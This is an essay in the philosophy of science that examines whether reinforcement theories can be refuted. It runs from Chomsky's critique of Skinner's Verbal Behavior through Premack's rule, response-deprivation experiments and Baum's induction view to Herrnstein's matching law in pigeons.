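The child who imitates an aeroplane is one of the easier examples to defend, because an experimenter could test whether the sound reinforces him. She could play noise through headphones so that he can't hear himself, and see whether he stops making the sound. She could also play his imitation back to him whenever he presses a button, and see whether he presses it more. Meehl had suggested similar tests for a rat that seems to turn right for the sake of turning right. So self-reinforcement can be tested, although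 Skinner did not test it here.

The claim that future readers reinforce a writer is harder to defend. They can't reinforce him under Skinner's own definition, because by the time they read the book he is dead and can't write more. Skinner would have to say that something in the writer's lifetime reinforced his writing, such as early praise or the pleasure of rereading a good sentence, and then find out what it was.

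Skinner's account also leaves unclear what reinforcers are supposed to increase. In the laboratory, he measured the strength of a response by how fast the animal kept responding after the rewards stopped. In *Verbal Behavior* he also counted loudness, pitch, speed and immediate repetition as signs of strength, and called overall frequency relevant but misleading. For example, he thought the owner of a treasured artwork would notice how quickly and forcefully a visitor called it beautiful. Chomsky replied that a soft murmur after a long silence may impress the owner just as much, though by Skinner's measures this would be a very weak response. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens a response, we can't tell whether anything has reinforced the remark when the signs of strength conflict.

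### Learning without a reward

Chomsky also argued that if psychologists identify reinforcers independently, the claim that learning requires them looks false. He cited experiments in which monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was a 30-second look out of a window. In others, rats learned to choose the arm of a maze that led to another, more complicated maze, and young birds followed a moving object and soon came to prefer it to others, without any reward the experimenter could observe.

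Only the birds are a problem for Skinner. The monkeys and rats are evidence against Hull's theory that reinforcers work by reducing a biological need, which Skinner rejected. Skinner could count the view from a window as a reinforcer, because an experimenter who opens the window after each correct choice has chosen the event in advance and can see whether it works. Behaviourists later complained that Chomsky spent six pages of the review on a theory that Skinner didn't hold. Virués-Ortega raised this complaint in an interview with Chomsky, *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* (2006), and Chomsky answered that he had never attributed the theory to Skinner. This is true, since he mentioned in the review that Skinner rejected it, but the monkeys are still not relevant to Skinner's own theory.

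The evidence about children is more relevant. Chomsky pointed out that a young child of immigrants may learn a second language from other children in the streets, very quickly and with a perfect accent, while the parents still struggle after years of practice. Nobody seems to be carefully shaping the child's speech. *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* describes a related textbook argument that parents don't consistently tell children whether their sentences are grammatical, and that children often ignore them when they do. If "reinforcement" means correction by parents, this is good evidence that learning a language doesn't require it. But a child who says "more juice" also gets juice, and the argument doesn't address rewards of that kind.

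Skinner could have explained the child in the street by saying that it is reinforcing to talk like one's friends. Chomsky anticipated this kind of answer in a footnote, where he imagined a child who watches an adult use a comb and then tries to comb his own hair. A follower of Skinner can always say that the child does this because he finds it reinforcing to behave like the adult. Chomsky wrote that every piece of behaviour has some accompanying circumstances, "and whatever they are, we can call them reinforcement". Skinner's direct test would rule this out, but we don't have such a test for most of the examples in *Verbal Behavior*.

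### Naming the stimulus afterwards

The review makes a parallel argument about what prompts a remark. Skinner wrote that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. Chomsky asked how Skinner would explain the person saying "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" instead. Skinner could only answer that a different property of the painting controlled that response. By the same reasoning, if we look at a red chair and say "red", the stimulus is the chair's redness, and if we say "chair", the stimulus is the property of being a chair.

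Skinner's explanation of a response by a property of the stimulus can never fail, because an object has as many properties as we have ways of describing it. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. He thought Skinner had stopped treating the stimulus as part of the outside world and was really talking about what the speaker had in mind.

Skinner's use of "deprivation" has the same fault when he applies the term outside the laboratory. He held that a request such as "Pass the salt" depends on a relevant deprivation, but at any moment a person has gone without countless things. Chomsky argued that we pick out lack of salt as the relevant deprivation only because the speaker asked for salt. It is even less clear what someone who says "Let me fix it" has been deprived of.

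This part of the argument is sound, but properties of a painting may still control what people say about it. We could ask visitors which country each painting in a gallery comes from, then vary the light, the subject and the brushwork to see what makes them answer "Dutch". We could use the results to predict their answers for paintings they have never seen, and those predictions could turn out to be wrong. But we couldn't predict that a visitor who hasn't been asked anything will bring up the camping trip.

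### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner didn't finish reading the review. In a lecture reprinted in the extended edition of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he recalled that he received a 55-page typescript in 1958, read half a dozen pages, "saw that it missed the point" and stopped. The most thorough reply came from Kenneth MacCorquodale, a psychologist who had written with Meehl about latent learning. *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Palmer, 2006) reports that *Language*, which had published the review, rejected it. The reply appeared in 1970 in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, and few people outside behaviour analysis have cited it.

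MacCorquodale agreed that *Verbal Behavior* was an untested hypothesis, but this doesn't make it false. He thought it odd to suspect a law of failing outside the laboratory, as if nature had separate laws for laboratories. Chomsky answered in a 1973 footnote, which Palmer reprints in full. He wrote that Skinner's statements are either plainly false when taken literally or vacuous, and that he had never tried to disprove Skinner with data. He added that MacCorquodale had "defended" the statements only by finding vacuous interpretations.

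Scientists usually assume that a law holds in new cases until they learn otherwise, so MacCorquodale was entitled to start from that assumption. But to apply a law about reinforcers to a conversation, we have to know what the reinforcers in the conversation are, and MacCorquodale offered a way to identify them.

Some events, such as food for a hungry animal, reinforce almost any member of a species. Anything else that reinforces is a *conditioned reinforcer*, which must have acquired this power by occurring together with something that already had it. Chomsky mentioned an experiment in which chimpanzees learned complex tasks to earn tokens that had become reinforcing through their association with food. On this view, the claim that praise reinforces a child would be false if praise had never accompanied anything else that reinforced her. The class of reinforcers is then limited, so the claim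 that speech requires reinforcement has content.

However, MacCorquodale conceded that nobody can in practice list the conditioned reinforcers for human beings. In the token experiment, the experimenters arranged the pairing and knew when it had happened, but nobody has kept such a record for a man of forty who talks to himself. By that age, almost every familiar sound has at some time come just before food, warmth or approval. If one pairing is enough to make a sound reinforcing, almost any familiar sound could be reinforcing for him. If it takes many, we can't tell which sounds have become reinforcing, because nobody has counted the pairings. The concession therefore seems to undo most of MacCorquodale's argument, because he showed that there is a limit in principle but not where it lies, and we can't reject a proposed reinforcer without knowing where the limit is.

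The concession matters less for a claim about a single reinforcer and a single person. A psychologist who can't list everything that reinforces a child can still ask the child's mother to say "good" whenever the child names a colour, and see whether the child names more colours.

We can also sometimes check whether a reinforcer is conditioned without knowing its history, because conditioned reinforcers should lose their effect once the pairing stops. According to Chomsky, later experiments found that the monkeys' interest in the view from the window was highly persistent, whereas acquired drives fade rapidly. This suggests that the view was reinforcing in its own right. MacCorquodale could then reasonably add it to the list for monkeys, as long as it also worked with other monkeys and other tasks. This check is hard to run on money or approval, because they keep bringing other rewards in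 ordinary life.

MacCorquodale also appealed to David Premack's experiments. Premack observed what an animal did when it was free to choose, and used this to predict which activities would reinforce others. With such data, a psychologist can't call an activity a reinforcer whenever it suits the argument. This is a better safeguard than a history of pairing, because we can take the measurements now. But it only works for activities that someone has measured, and Skinner had no such measurements for the examples in his book.

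### Interpretation and prediction

Palmer, who calls himself a partisan, considers the review unsound and the reply devastating. He argues that Chomsky missed the difference between an experiment and an interpretation. Skinner was using principles from controlled experiments to interpret events that nobody could control. He compared this to astronomy, most of which also relies on principles from laboratories. This is a good defence of interpretation in general, but astronomers can also measure the positions of the planets, predict the next eclipse and see whether it happens. Skinner had measured only the talking when he said that reinforcement keeps a man talking to himself.

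Palmer has a more convincing example. Someone tells a joke and everybody laughs, but he doesn't tell it again to the same people. This looks like a reinforcer that failed. Palmer argues that the audience has now heard the joke, so the laughter should make him more likely to tell it to new people in a similar situation. That prediction would be wrong if he never told it again. MacCorquodale had also complained that Chomsky ignored Skinner's insistence that many causes act on speech at once. Naming the other causes before seeing the result, as Palmer does here, makes the prediction more precise, but naming them only after the prediction fails protects the theory from any result.

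Palmer also provides evidence that Skinner did not intend "reinforcing" to mean "enjoyable". In 1971 Chomsky wrote that when Skinner calls a fascinating hobby reinforcing, he can't be claiming that behaviour leading to the hobby will become more probable, and must mean that we enjoy it. "That is precisely what I did claim," Skinner wrote of the first meaning in a note that Palmer quotes, and he denied that he meant the second. Chomsky was therefore wrong about what Skinner meant by the word, but right about the evidence. Skinner had the same grounds for saying that talking to himself reinforces the man as anyone has for saying that the man likes it, namely that he keeps doing it.

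In *Meta-scientific eliminativism*, Collins (2007) argues that everyday talk of beliefs and desires may be indispensable for getting along with people but is unsuited to a science of how the mind works. He finds support for this view in Chomsky's review, which is often remembered as a defence of beliefs and desires against a psychologist who wanted to get rid of them. On his reading, Chomsky's main complaint was that Skinner had brought the everyday concepts back into science under new names. This fits a passage in which Chomsky hoped that psychologists would explain ordinary descriptions of behaviour, or perhaps replace them with a better scheme. It also means that the review does not support replacing "it reinforced her" with "she wanted to", since that explanation is just as empty if the only evidence of the want is the behaviour.

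The review became one of the founding documents of cognitive psychology, and *Language* reprinted it in 2024. Its success isn't good evidence that its arguments are right. *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* attributes that success partly to the intellectual taste of the time, the legacy of the 1960s and the way linguists saw their own discipline. The later successes of behaviour analysis don't show that the arguments are wrong, either. Palmer describes programmes that use reinforcement to teach speech to children with autism, and one that teaches most children to read in under 30 hours, but he admits that these don't bear directly on what Chomsky said. They may show that reinforcement can teach language skills, but not that children ordinarily learn to talk this way.

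Chomsky described experiments that apply reinforcement to speech without any of the faults he found in Skinner's book. The experimenter says "good" or "right" whenever a person produces, for example, a plural noun. The person then produces more plural nouns, usually without noticing what is happening. A 1958 survey covered several dozen such experiments, most of which had positive results. Chomsky called these applications "nontrivial", though he doubted that we can learn much from them about normal conversation.

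In these experiments, someone chose the word "good" as the reinforcer beforehand and counted the plurals, so they could have found no change. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner started from the fact that people talk to themselves or write books, and then supplied a reinforcer to explain it. Chomsky's charge of emptiness is fair against this use of the concept, but it doesn't apply to the experiments, or to a theory of reinforcement that makes only claims that can be tested in the same way. Such a theory would explain much less about why people talk as they do than Skinner had hoped.

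## Can a reinforcer be identified before it is used?

The experimenters who said "good" after every plural noun guessed in advance that it would be a reinforcer. If it had failed, they could have tried another word without giving up any theory. A theory that predicts which events will strengthen which responses is more open to refutation. Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is a simple example. It predicts that whatever has strengthened one response will strengthen every other response the animal can learn. Experiments in the 1960s and 1970s contradicted both this law and the rule that David Premack proposed in its place, and led to a third theory that has done better than either.

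### Reinforcers that work on only some responses

In experiments published in 1975, Sara Shettleworth gave each hungry hamster food for one chosen action. Hamsters that earned food by digging, scrabbling at the wall or rearing up on their hind legs soon spent much more time doing so. When hamsters earned it by washing their faces, scratching themselves or scent marking, the time they spent on the action changed little. Under the Weak Law, food should have strengthened all six actions, unless some were unlearnable.

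Meehl had excused failures in which the animal is visibly doing something else, such as his cat eating the liver it was supposed to carry. The same excuse may apply to the hamsters. Shettleworth also found that hamsters waiting for their daily meal dug, scrabbled and reared more at that time and groomed less. A hamster that expects food may therefore be too busy looking for it to wash its face. Nobody was training these hamsters, so the excuse isn't circular. But it means that we can't predict what food will strengthen until we know how hungry hamsters behave around feeding time, and the Weak Law doesn't include that information.

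Animal trainers had run into the same problem earlier. *Rethinking Reinforcement* (Baum, 2012) describes how Keller and Marian Breland tried to train various species with food. Their pigs started rooting wooden coins as if they were food, and their raccoons started cleaning the coins.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling found a similar limit on punishers in 1966. They let rats drink sweetened water from a tube, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Some rats later received electric shocks to the feet, while others became ill from X-rays or a drug. The rats that had been ill then avoided the sweet taste but not the flash and click, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Rats can evidently perceive both kinds of cue, so the failures weren't due to an inability to perceive them. This result doesn't directly refute the Weak Law, which is about reinforcers and responses, but it makes it less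 plausible that a consequence works equally well on everything that comes before it.

Premack tested the Weak Law more directly with four Cebus monkeys in 1963. *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* describes four devices that he could bolt to the front of a monkey's cage: a plunger, a hinged door, an ordinary lever and a lever that moved horizontally. He first measured how often each monkey used each device during an hour when using it earned no reward. One monkey, Chicko, operated the horizontal lever 543 times an hour, the door 382 times, the ordinary lever 270 times and the plunger 78 times.

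Premack then gave the monkeys two devices at a time and locked one of them. Using the free device unlocked the other for a single use. When the plunger unlocked the door, Chicko's use of the plunger rose from 78 to 214 times an hour. When the horizontal lever unlocked the door, his use of that lever fell from 543 to 424. Access to the door therefore reinforced his use of the plunger but not his use of the lever.

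A defender of the Weak Law could object that Chicko already used the horizontal lever very often, and that nobody had shown that anything could make him use it more. But the ordinary lever meets Meehl's requirement. Chicko used it 342 times an hour instead of 270 when it unlocked the horizontal lever, so this response was learnable. When it unlocked the door, he used it 245 times. The door had strengthened his use of the plunger but not a second response known to be learnable, which is what Meehl said would refute the law. This is only one monkey, but Premack thought it was the first direct test of the assumption, and that the assumption might have survived for so long because nobody had tested it.

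### Premack's rule

Premack (1959) had predicted this pattern in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, where he proposed that one response will reinforce another "if and only if" its independent rate is greater. The *independent rate* is how often the animal makes a response when it is freely available. He later compared the share of time an animal spends on each activity in a *free baseline*, a period when all the relevant activities are available without restriction.

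This changes a reinforcer from a stimulus, such as Meehl's sunflower seeds, to an opportunity to do something, such as eating the seeds, and we can't say whether that opportunity reinforces until we know what the animal has to do to get it. Suppose an animal spends most of its time on activity A, less on B and least on C. Then A should reinforce both of the others, B should reinforce C but not A, and C should reinforce neither. Chicko's door was like B. A psychologist who tested only A and C would conclude that some activities are reinforcers and others aren't.

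The rule isn't circular, because the experimenter measures the baseline before arranging any reward. It also explains why the Weak Law had looked right. Psychologists usually studied hungry rats, which spend far more time eating than pressing a lever when both are available, so food was bound to work as a reinforcer in test after test.

Premack looked for cases where the usual relation would reverse. He put a pinball machine next to a candy dispenser and tested all 33 children in a first-grade class, whose average age was 6.7. In one 15-minute session the children could play and eat as they liked, and in another he made one activity depend on the other. Children who had eaten more than they played later played more to get candy, but didn't eat more to play. Children who had played more did the opposite and ate more candy to get to the machine.

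In 1962 Premack reversed the reinforcement relation between running and drinking within the same rats. When he arranged conditions that made the rats more likely to run in a wheel than to drink, running reinforced drinking. When he made drinking more likely than running, drinking reinforced running. *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement* (Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner, 1967) summarises the experiment.

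Meehl could have accounted for this result by adding that water reinforces thirsty rats and that running reinforces rats that have been shut in. His Martian already knew that sunflower seeds work only on rats that haven't eaten recently, and Premack made each activity more or less probable by changing how long the rats had gone without it. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, acknowledge that the rat experiment can be read this way. The monkeys are better evidence, because Premack didn't deprive them of anything.

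However, only one of the monkeys, Chicko, gave clear results. Willy used all four devices about equally and showed no reinforcement, as the rule predicts for an animal without preferences. The other two had small and inconsistent preferences, and some of their results went against the rule. For example, Gimbel used the horizontal lever 424 times an hour and the plunger 131 times. He should have used the plunger more when it unlocked the lever, but he used it only 82 times. Premack ran these tests on consecutive days, whereas he had left four days between the baseline sessions on each device, and monkeys lose interest when they see the same device every day. This could explain Gimbel's decline, but Chicko had the same schedule and still showed large increases.

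Chicko's use of the ordinary lever also raises a difficulty. When he had only one item at a time, he used the lever 270 times an hour and the door 382 times, so the door should have reinforced lever use. Premack counted the two as roughly equal because Chicko didn't consistently prefer either when he had both at once. Premack had made this measurement before the test, so he wasn't inventing an excuse afterwards. But if two baseline measurements give different predictions, the rule needs to specify in advance which one counts.

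Teachers and therapists took up the rule quickly. In 1969 one researcher had boys at a summer camp brush their teeth before they could go swimming, and they brushed much more. In another study, first and second graders wrote faster or better, depending on which got them into the playroom. But Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan point out that practitioners often guess which activity is more probable instead of measuring it. Without a measurement, these successes are weak evidence for the rule, because if swimming had failed to increase brushing, the researcher could have concluded that the boys liked swimming less than he had thought.

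### A ratio that leaves things as they were

Premack himself found a problem with the rule. In work reported in 1965, he let rats drink only if they ran, on a schedule that kept running and drinking in the same proportion as at baseline, when both were freely available. The rats didn't run more than before. He concluded that a schedule must also reduce the rewarding activity below its baseline, and treated this as a second condition alongside his rule.

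Eisenberger and colleagues found the same problem with college students. They seated 39 students in front of a metal bar and a wheel with a handle, and told them they could turn the wheel, press the bar, do both or do nothing for five minutes. For the next five minutes the wheel was locked, and each press of the bar unlocked it for ten seconds. All but three students had spent more time on the wheel than on the bar in the first five minutes, so by Premack's rule the chance to turn the wheel should have reinforced pressing the bar.

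The wheel increased bar pressing only in the group of students who had rarely pressed the bar to begin with. Of these 18 students, 14 pressed more once pressing unlocked the wheel, compared with 7 of the 18 who had pressed more often. Most of the students in this second group had already been pressing often enough to turn the wheel for as long as they wanted without pressing more.

Eisenberger and colleagues considered three explanations. Premack's rule might hold only for activities that are rare to begin with. It might hold only if the schedule also reduces the more probable activity. Or the difference in probability might not matter, and an activity might increase whenever a person has to do more of it to keep up another activity. If the last explanation is right, even a less probable activity can be a reinforcer.

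### Response deprivation

William Timberlake and James Allison developed the last explanation into a general theory in 1974, and called it *response deprivation*. They treated the free baseline as the balance that an animal prefers. If a schedule would disturb the balance, the animal changes its behaviour to restore as much of it as it can. The required activity should therefore increase when

I/C > Oi/Oc

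Here I is the amount of the required activity that earns an amount C of the other, contingent activity. Oi and Oc are the amounts of the two activities in the free baseline. An animal that sticks to its baseline amount of the required activity, Oi, earns Oi × C/I of the contingent activity. The inequality holds exactly when this is less than Oc, the amount the animal would choose. If the inequality is reversed and the animal can't refuse what it earns, it gets more than it wants, and the required activity should decrease.

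Suppose that a child with a free hour reads for 10 minutes and plays for 30. By Premack's rule, play can reinforce reading, but reading can't reinforce play. The two theories make these predictions:

| Schedule | I/C | Oi/Oc | Premack's rule | Response deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes of reading earn 10 of play | 1 | 1/3 | More reading | More reading |
| 5 minutes of reading earn 30 of play | 1/6 | 1/3 | More reading | No increase |
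| 20 minutes of play earn 5 of reading | 4 | 3 | No increase | More play |
| 5 minutes of play earn 5 of reading | 1 | 3 | No increase | No increase |

If 5 minutes of reading earn the child 30 minutes of play, she can get all the play she wants by reading for 5 minutes, so she has no reason to read for more than her usual 10. If instead 20 minutes of play earn her 5 minutes of reading, her usual 30 minutes of play earn only 7.5 minutes of reading, and she would have to play for 40 minutes to read for her usual 10. The theory therefore predicts that she will play for more than 30 minutes, but not how much more. Reading would then reinforce play, which Premack's rule doesn't allow.

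The theories agree whenever one unit of the required activity earns one unit of the other, as in the top and bottom rows. I/C is then 1, and the inequality holds exactly when the contingent activity has the higher baseline. Premack mostly used one-to-one schedules, as with Chicko, who got one use of the locked device for each use of the free one. This is why his experiments supported his rule, although the difference in probability wasn't the cause if response deprivation is right.

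### Experiments that separate the two theories

In their next experiment, Eisenberger and colleagues reversed the arrangement, requiring 27 students to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. They focused on the 21 who turned the wheel more than they pressed the bar, but whose pressing the schedule would reduce below baseline. According to Premack's rule, these students shouldn't turn the wheel more, but 16 did. The median number of wheel movements, counted in eighths of a turn, rose from 323 to 695.

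Perhaps the students turned the wheel more only because they were pressing the bar less. The researchers therefore told another 11 students not to press the bar. Eight met the same criterion for pressing, and all 8 turned the wheel less than before. The instructions might also have hinted that the students were supposed to turn the wheel, so in a final experiment, high-school students had to discover that ten movements of a knob unlocked a lever. Ten of the 12 crucial students moved the knob more, and the median rose from 40.5 to 160.

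*Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes* (Timberlake and Wozny, 1979) reports a similar experiment with hungry rats. It was a harder test, because few psychologists had ever managed to reinforce eating. The rats spent 20 minutes a day in a running wheel with a food dish attached. Timberlake and Wozny first measured each rat's baseline, which was how much it ran and ate when it could do both freely. They then set up two schedules, one in which the rats had to run to get food and one in which they had to eat to unlock the wheel. On either schedule, a rat that did only its baseline amount of the required activity would get a third of its baseline amount of the other.

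The rats ran more when running earned food, and ate more when eating earned access to the wheel. The six rats that completed both schedules ate for an average of 726 of the 1,200 seconds when eating unlocked the wheel, compared with 653 seconds when they had food but no wheel. They ran for 521 seconds when running earned food, compared with 441 when they had only the wheel. Timberlake and Wozny also gave the rats the same amount of the earned activity for free, in some sessions at the same times as the rats had earned it. The rats did less of the required activity in these sessions than on the schedule, so the increase came from having to earn access, rather than from having less of it or getting it at intervals.

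The rats were equally hungry throughout, so a Weak Law with an added condition about hunger can't explain the reversal. Premack's rule can't explain it either, because the same baselines led to opposite results. Premack had already suggested a way to save the rule. A rat whose baseline includes more eating than running may use up its eating faster, and once it has more running than eating left to do, running could reinforce eating. Timberlake and Wozny reasoned that rats who reached this point sooner should show a larger increase in eating. They found no such relation, though with so few rats this isn't strong evidence by itself. Premack's earlier result is more damaging, because a schedule that preserved the baseline proportions had no effect, even though it also left more of one activity to do than of the other.

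Edward Konarski and his colleagues tested the theory in classrooms. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan report that schoolchildren with a free choice spent much more time colouring than doing simple arithmetic. When a schedule restricted arithmetic enough, the children coloured more to get access to it. In another study, with special education students, Konarski's group measured arithmetic and writing and found that each activity, when restricted enough, could reinforce the other. A teacher relying on Premack's rule would not have offered arithmetic as a reward for colouring, because the children spent less time on it when they could choose freely.

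Response deprivation also predicts that the same event can reward or punish the same response. Heth and Warren (1978), in *Response deprivation and response satiation as determinants of instrumental performance*, tested this with 16 students who could press one button for a display of coloured lights and another for music. After a four-minute baseline, the experimenters disconnected the music button and made music follow the lights automatically. Half of the students got 1 second of music after 5 seconds of lights, much less than they had chosen. The other half got 15 seconds of music after the same amount of lights, more than they had chosen.

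All eight students who got too little music turned on the lights more, for an average of 159 seconds instead of 75. All eight who got too much turned them on less, for 37 seconds instead of 81. Both groups returned to roughly their original levels when they could choose freely again. Some of this difference arose because 15 seconds of music leave less time for lights. But when Heth and Warren counted only the time without music, the first group's use of the lights still rose, from 60 to 77 per cent, and the second group's fell from 58 to 31 per cent. This music would therefore have to appear as both a reward and a punisher on any fixed list of the two.

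### Where the deprivation rule falls short

Response deprivation predicts whether an activity will increase, but not by how much. Timberlake and Wozny compared five mathematical models for predicting the amount. Only one, which Timberlake had developed from response deprivation, fitted the data from both schedules. It did badly when the rats had just one activity available, predicting 870 seconds of eating when they ate for 653. Models that did better in that situation underestimated how much the rats did on the schedules.

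The predicted direction is sometimes wrong too. Heth and Warren mention James Mazur's experiment on running and drinking in rats, in which the results didn't entirely fit the theory when the schedule was close to the baseline ratio. Gimbel didn't use the plunger more, which also counts against response deprivation, at least if we use his single-device baselines. On a one-to-one schedule, 131 uses of the plunger would have got him only 131 uses of the lever, when he wanted 424.

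Shettleworth's hamsters pose a more general problem. If an animal hardly ever makes a response in the baseline, Oi is close to zero, and almost any schedule satisfies the inequality. So the theory predicts that a hungry hamster will wash its face more to get food, just as it will dig more. To explain why face-washing doesn't increase, we need to know something about how hamsters behave when they expect food, which we can't learn from their baselines. Timberlake and Wozny saw a hint of the same problem in their rats, which paused after eating on both schedules, whichever activity was required.

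The theory also depends on the baseline staying the same. Timberlake and Wozny's rats ran less and ate more during the experiment, perhaps because they were getting older. If a prediction failed, a defender could say that the animal's preferences had changed since the baseline was measured. Experimenters can guard against this by measuring the baseline again afterwards, as both Timberlake and Wozny and Heth and Warren did. If it has returned to its old level, that explanation is much less convincing.

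Practitioners seldom measure a baseline first. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan cite as support a 1970 programme in which adults let truants do things they enjoyed in return for going to school, after which attendance rose sharply. Nobody had measured a baseline, but Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan say the schedule probably reversed the students' usual proportions of school and leisure. They may be right, but the programme measured only attendance, and inferring the deprivation from the improvement is as circular as the psychologist's first answer about the rat. A better example is a 1983 experiment with people in hospital for schizophrenia. They made fewer obscene remarks and more appropriate ones when the experimenter made these remarks affect how much coffee they could drink, relative to their usual amount.

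Baum objects that neither Premack nor Timberlake and Allison explain why animals have the baselines they do, such as why a hungry rat spends more time eating than pressing a lever. He thinks the answer lies in evolution. The question is fair, though a theory can make good predictions from a measurement without explaining it. De Haan and Simon report a proposed explanation, in which Borgstede and a colleague derived response deprivation from the covariance-based law of effect as one of several kinds of adaptation. The derivation connects the rule to a wider theory, but it isn't a new test of the rule.

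### Doing without response strength

According to the response deprivation hypothesis, rats run more because the schedule keeps them from getting their usual amount of food unless they do. This explanation does not need Thorndike's assumption that food strengthens a connection between the wheel and running. Some behaviour analysts have concluded that psychologists should give up the idea of strengthening altogether.

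Baum disputes Skinner's assumption that a reinforcer strengthens whatever it follows. He says that a pizza arriving while he is watching television doesn't make him more inclined to watch television. He also cites experiments like Staddon and Simmelhag's, in which food increased activities that it didn't closely follow. Pigeons flapped their wings and rats ran soon after each delivery of food, but they stopped before the next.

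In Baum's alternative, learning is a change in how an animal divides its time among activities. Food, mates, predators and injuries directly affect survival and reproduction, and evolution has made animals respond to each with suitable activities. Baum says these events *induce* the activities, as food induces pecking in pigeons. If an experimenter makes food depend on pressing a lever, pressing becomes one of the activities related to food, so food induces pressing too. The pressing brings more food, which induces more pressing.

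Baum supports this with a 1958 experiment in which Reid trained rats and pigeons to respond for food and students to respond for tokens. Reid then stopped the rewards for three days, until they had given up responding. When he gave them a single free piece of food or token, they immediately started responding again. The free reward hadn't followed a response, so it couldn't have strengthened one. In another experiment, a squirrel monkey that had learned to press a lever to avoid electric shocks kept pressing it when doing so produced shocks. Baum argues that the shocks now induced the pressing.

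Defenders of strengthening can accept Reid's result, because they have long held that food can also act as a signal that more food is available. The free piece may have been a signal, while the earlier pieces had strengthened the response. Baum thinks food acts only as a signal. Reid's experiment can't settle this, because both sides expect the animals to start responding again.

Baum contrasts theories about single responses and what immediately follows them with theories about activities that extend over time, and writes that "no experimental test can decide between them". Experiments can refute a particular theory of either kind, but its supporters can always invent another of the same kind. He prefers the second kind because he finds its explanations more plausible and elegant. By his account, then, giving up the idea of strengthening doesn't make the general framework any easier to refute.

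His specific claims are easier to test. He says that the monkey pressed for shocks only because of its earlier training, so a monkey without that training shouldn't do it. He also defines important events by their effect on survival and reproduction, a criterion that doesn't depend on learning. This criterion works well for food and predators but is harder to apply to smiles and eye contact, which he also includes, because we know much less about how they affected our ancestors. And if the only evidence that an activity is related to food is that food induces it, the explanation is circular again.

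The dispute may be partly about words. De Haan and Simon argue that Baum's induction can be expressed in terms of the covariance-based law, as the effect of behavioural selection on how an animal divides its time. If they are right, an experiment that supports one description will often support the other.

*On the "Strength" of Behavior* lists Baum, Staddon, Timberlake and Timothy Shahan among the critics of response strength, and Palmer among its defenders. Some behaviour analysts complain that their colleagues rely on a hidden strengthening process while denying that they have a theory of it, and that such a theory is probably unfalsifiable. Some versions are unfalsifiable. If a response that becomes more frequent has grown stronger, and one that doesn't has also grown stronger but faces competition from other responses, no observation could count against the theory. But a version that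 specifies when strength will increase, and how the increase will show, could fail as Premack's rule did.

The alternative these critics favour is that animals learn what predicts what. On this view, food gives a hungry rat a reason to use what it has learned about the lever, rather than strengthening lever pressing. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which an animal learns in two steps. In a design that St. Claire-Smith and MacLaren used in 1983, an animal's response first produces a neutral stimulus, such as a noise. The experimenter then pairs the noise with food while the animal has no chance to respond, and afterwards lets it respond again. If it has learned that the response predicts the noise and that the noise predicts food, it should respond more than control animals, for which a different stimulus came before the food.

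Animals in the experimental group did respond more. Even if the noise was mildly rewarding from the start, that would not explain the difference, because the control group had produced the same noise equally often. A defender of strengthening would have to explain how pairing the noise with food strengthened an earlier response that food had never followed. If the two groups had responded equally, that would have been evidence against the prediction theory.

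*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) describes several other experiments on how animals organise the activities that food induces, including the effects of physical constraints and of competition between activities. López-Tolsa and Pellón still regard reinforcement as the primary mechanism for explaining behaviour.

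The prediction theory can also be hard to refute. A rat that doesn't press the lever may not have learned that pressing brings food, or it may have learned this but not be hungry, or be afraid of the lever. Nobody can observe the prediction itself, so a defender can blame any failure on the rat's motivation unless the theory specifies in advance how an animal in a given condition will act on what it has learned. St. Claire-Smith and MacLaren avoided this problem by comparing groups that differed only in which stimulus came before food. In most situations we have no such comparison, and a theory limited to the claim that animals learn what predicts what is then no easier to refute than the theory that rewards strengthen behaviour. It is harder to refute than response deprivation, which at least specifies which two baselines to measure and which way the behaviour should change.

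## When does reading value off choices rule anything out?

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a more exact rule than response deprivation, for animals that can earn food in two ways. Under his *matching law*, the share of responses that an animal gives to one option equals that option's share of the rewards:

B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the animal gets from them. A pigeon that gets two-thirds of its food by pecking the left key should make two-thirds of its pecks there. If it makes only half its pecks there, the law is wrong.

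Psychologists have also used the law in reverse, to work out how much a reward is worth to an animal from how often the animal chooses it. Economists similarly infer what shoppers prefer from what they buy. Explaining a single choice this way is circular. But if the same values have to explain many choices, some combinations of choices are impossible to explain.

### Matching in pigeons

Herrnstein, in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency*, described a 1961 experiment with three hungry pigeons and two keys. Food became available on each key at irregular intervals, and the next peck on that key collected it. He varied the average interval on each key but kept the total supply at about one feeding every 1.5 minutes. In one arrangement, food became available every 9 minutes on one key and every 1.8 minutes on the other, so the richer key supplied about 83 per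 cent of the food. For 1.5 seconds after a pigeon switched keys, no peck could earn food.

Herrnstein measured the last five sessions of each arrangement, after the birds had had weeks to settle down. The share of pecks they gave a key differed from the share of food it delivered by at most about 8 per cent, with no regular pattern in the errors.

The arrangement did not force this result. Food waited until the pigeon collected it, so a bird that visited both keys now and then would have got nearly all of it, whether it made 30 or 70 per cent of its pecks on the left. On some other schedules, the matching law can't fail. If each key delivers food after every fiftieth peck on it, for example, the pigeon's food will be divided between the keys in the same proportion as its pecks, however it divides them.

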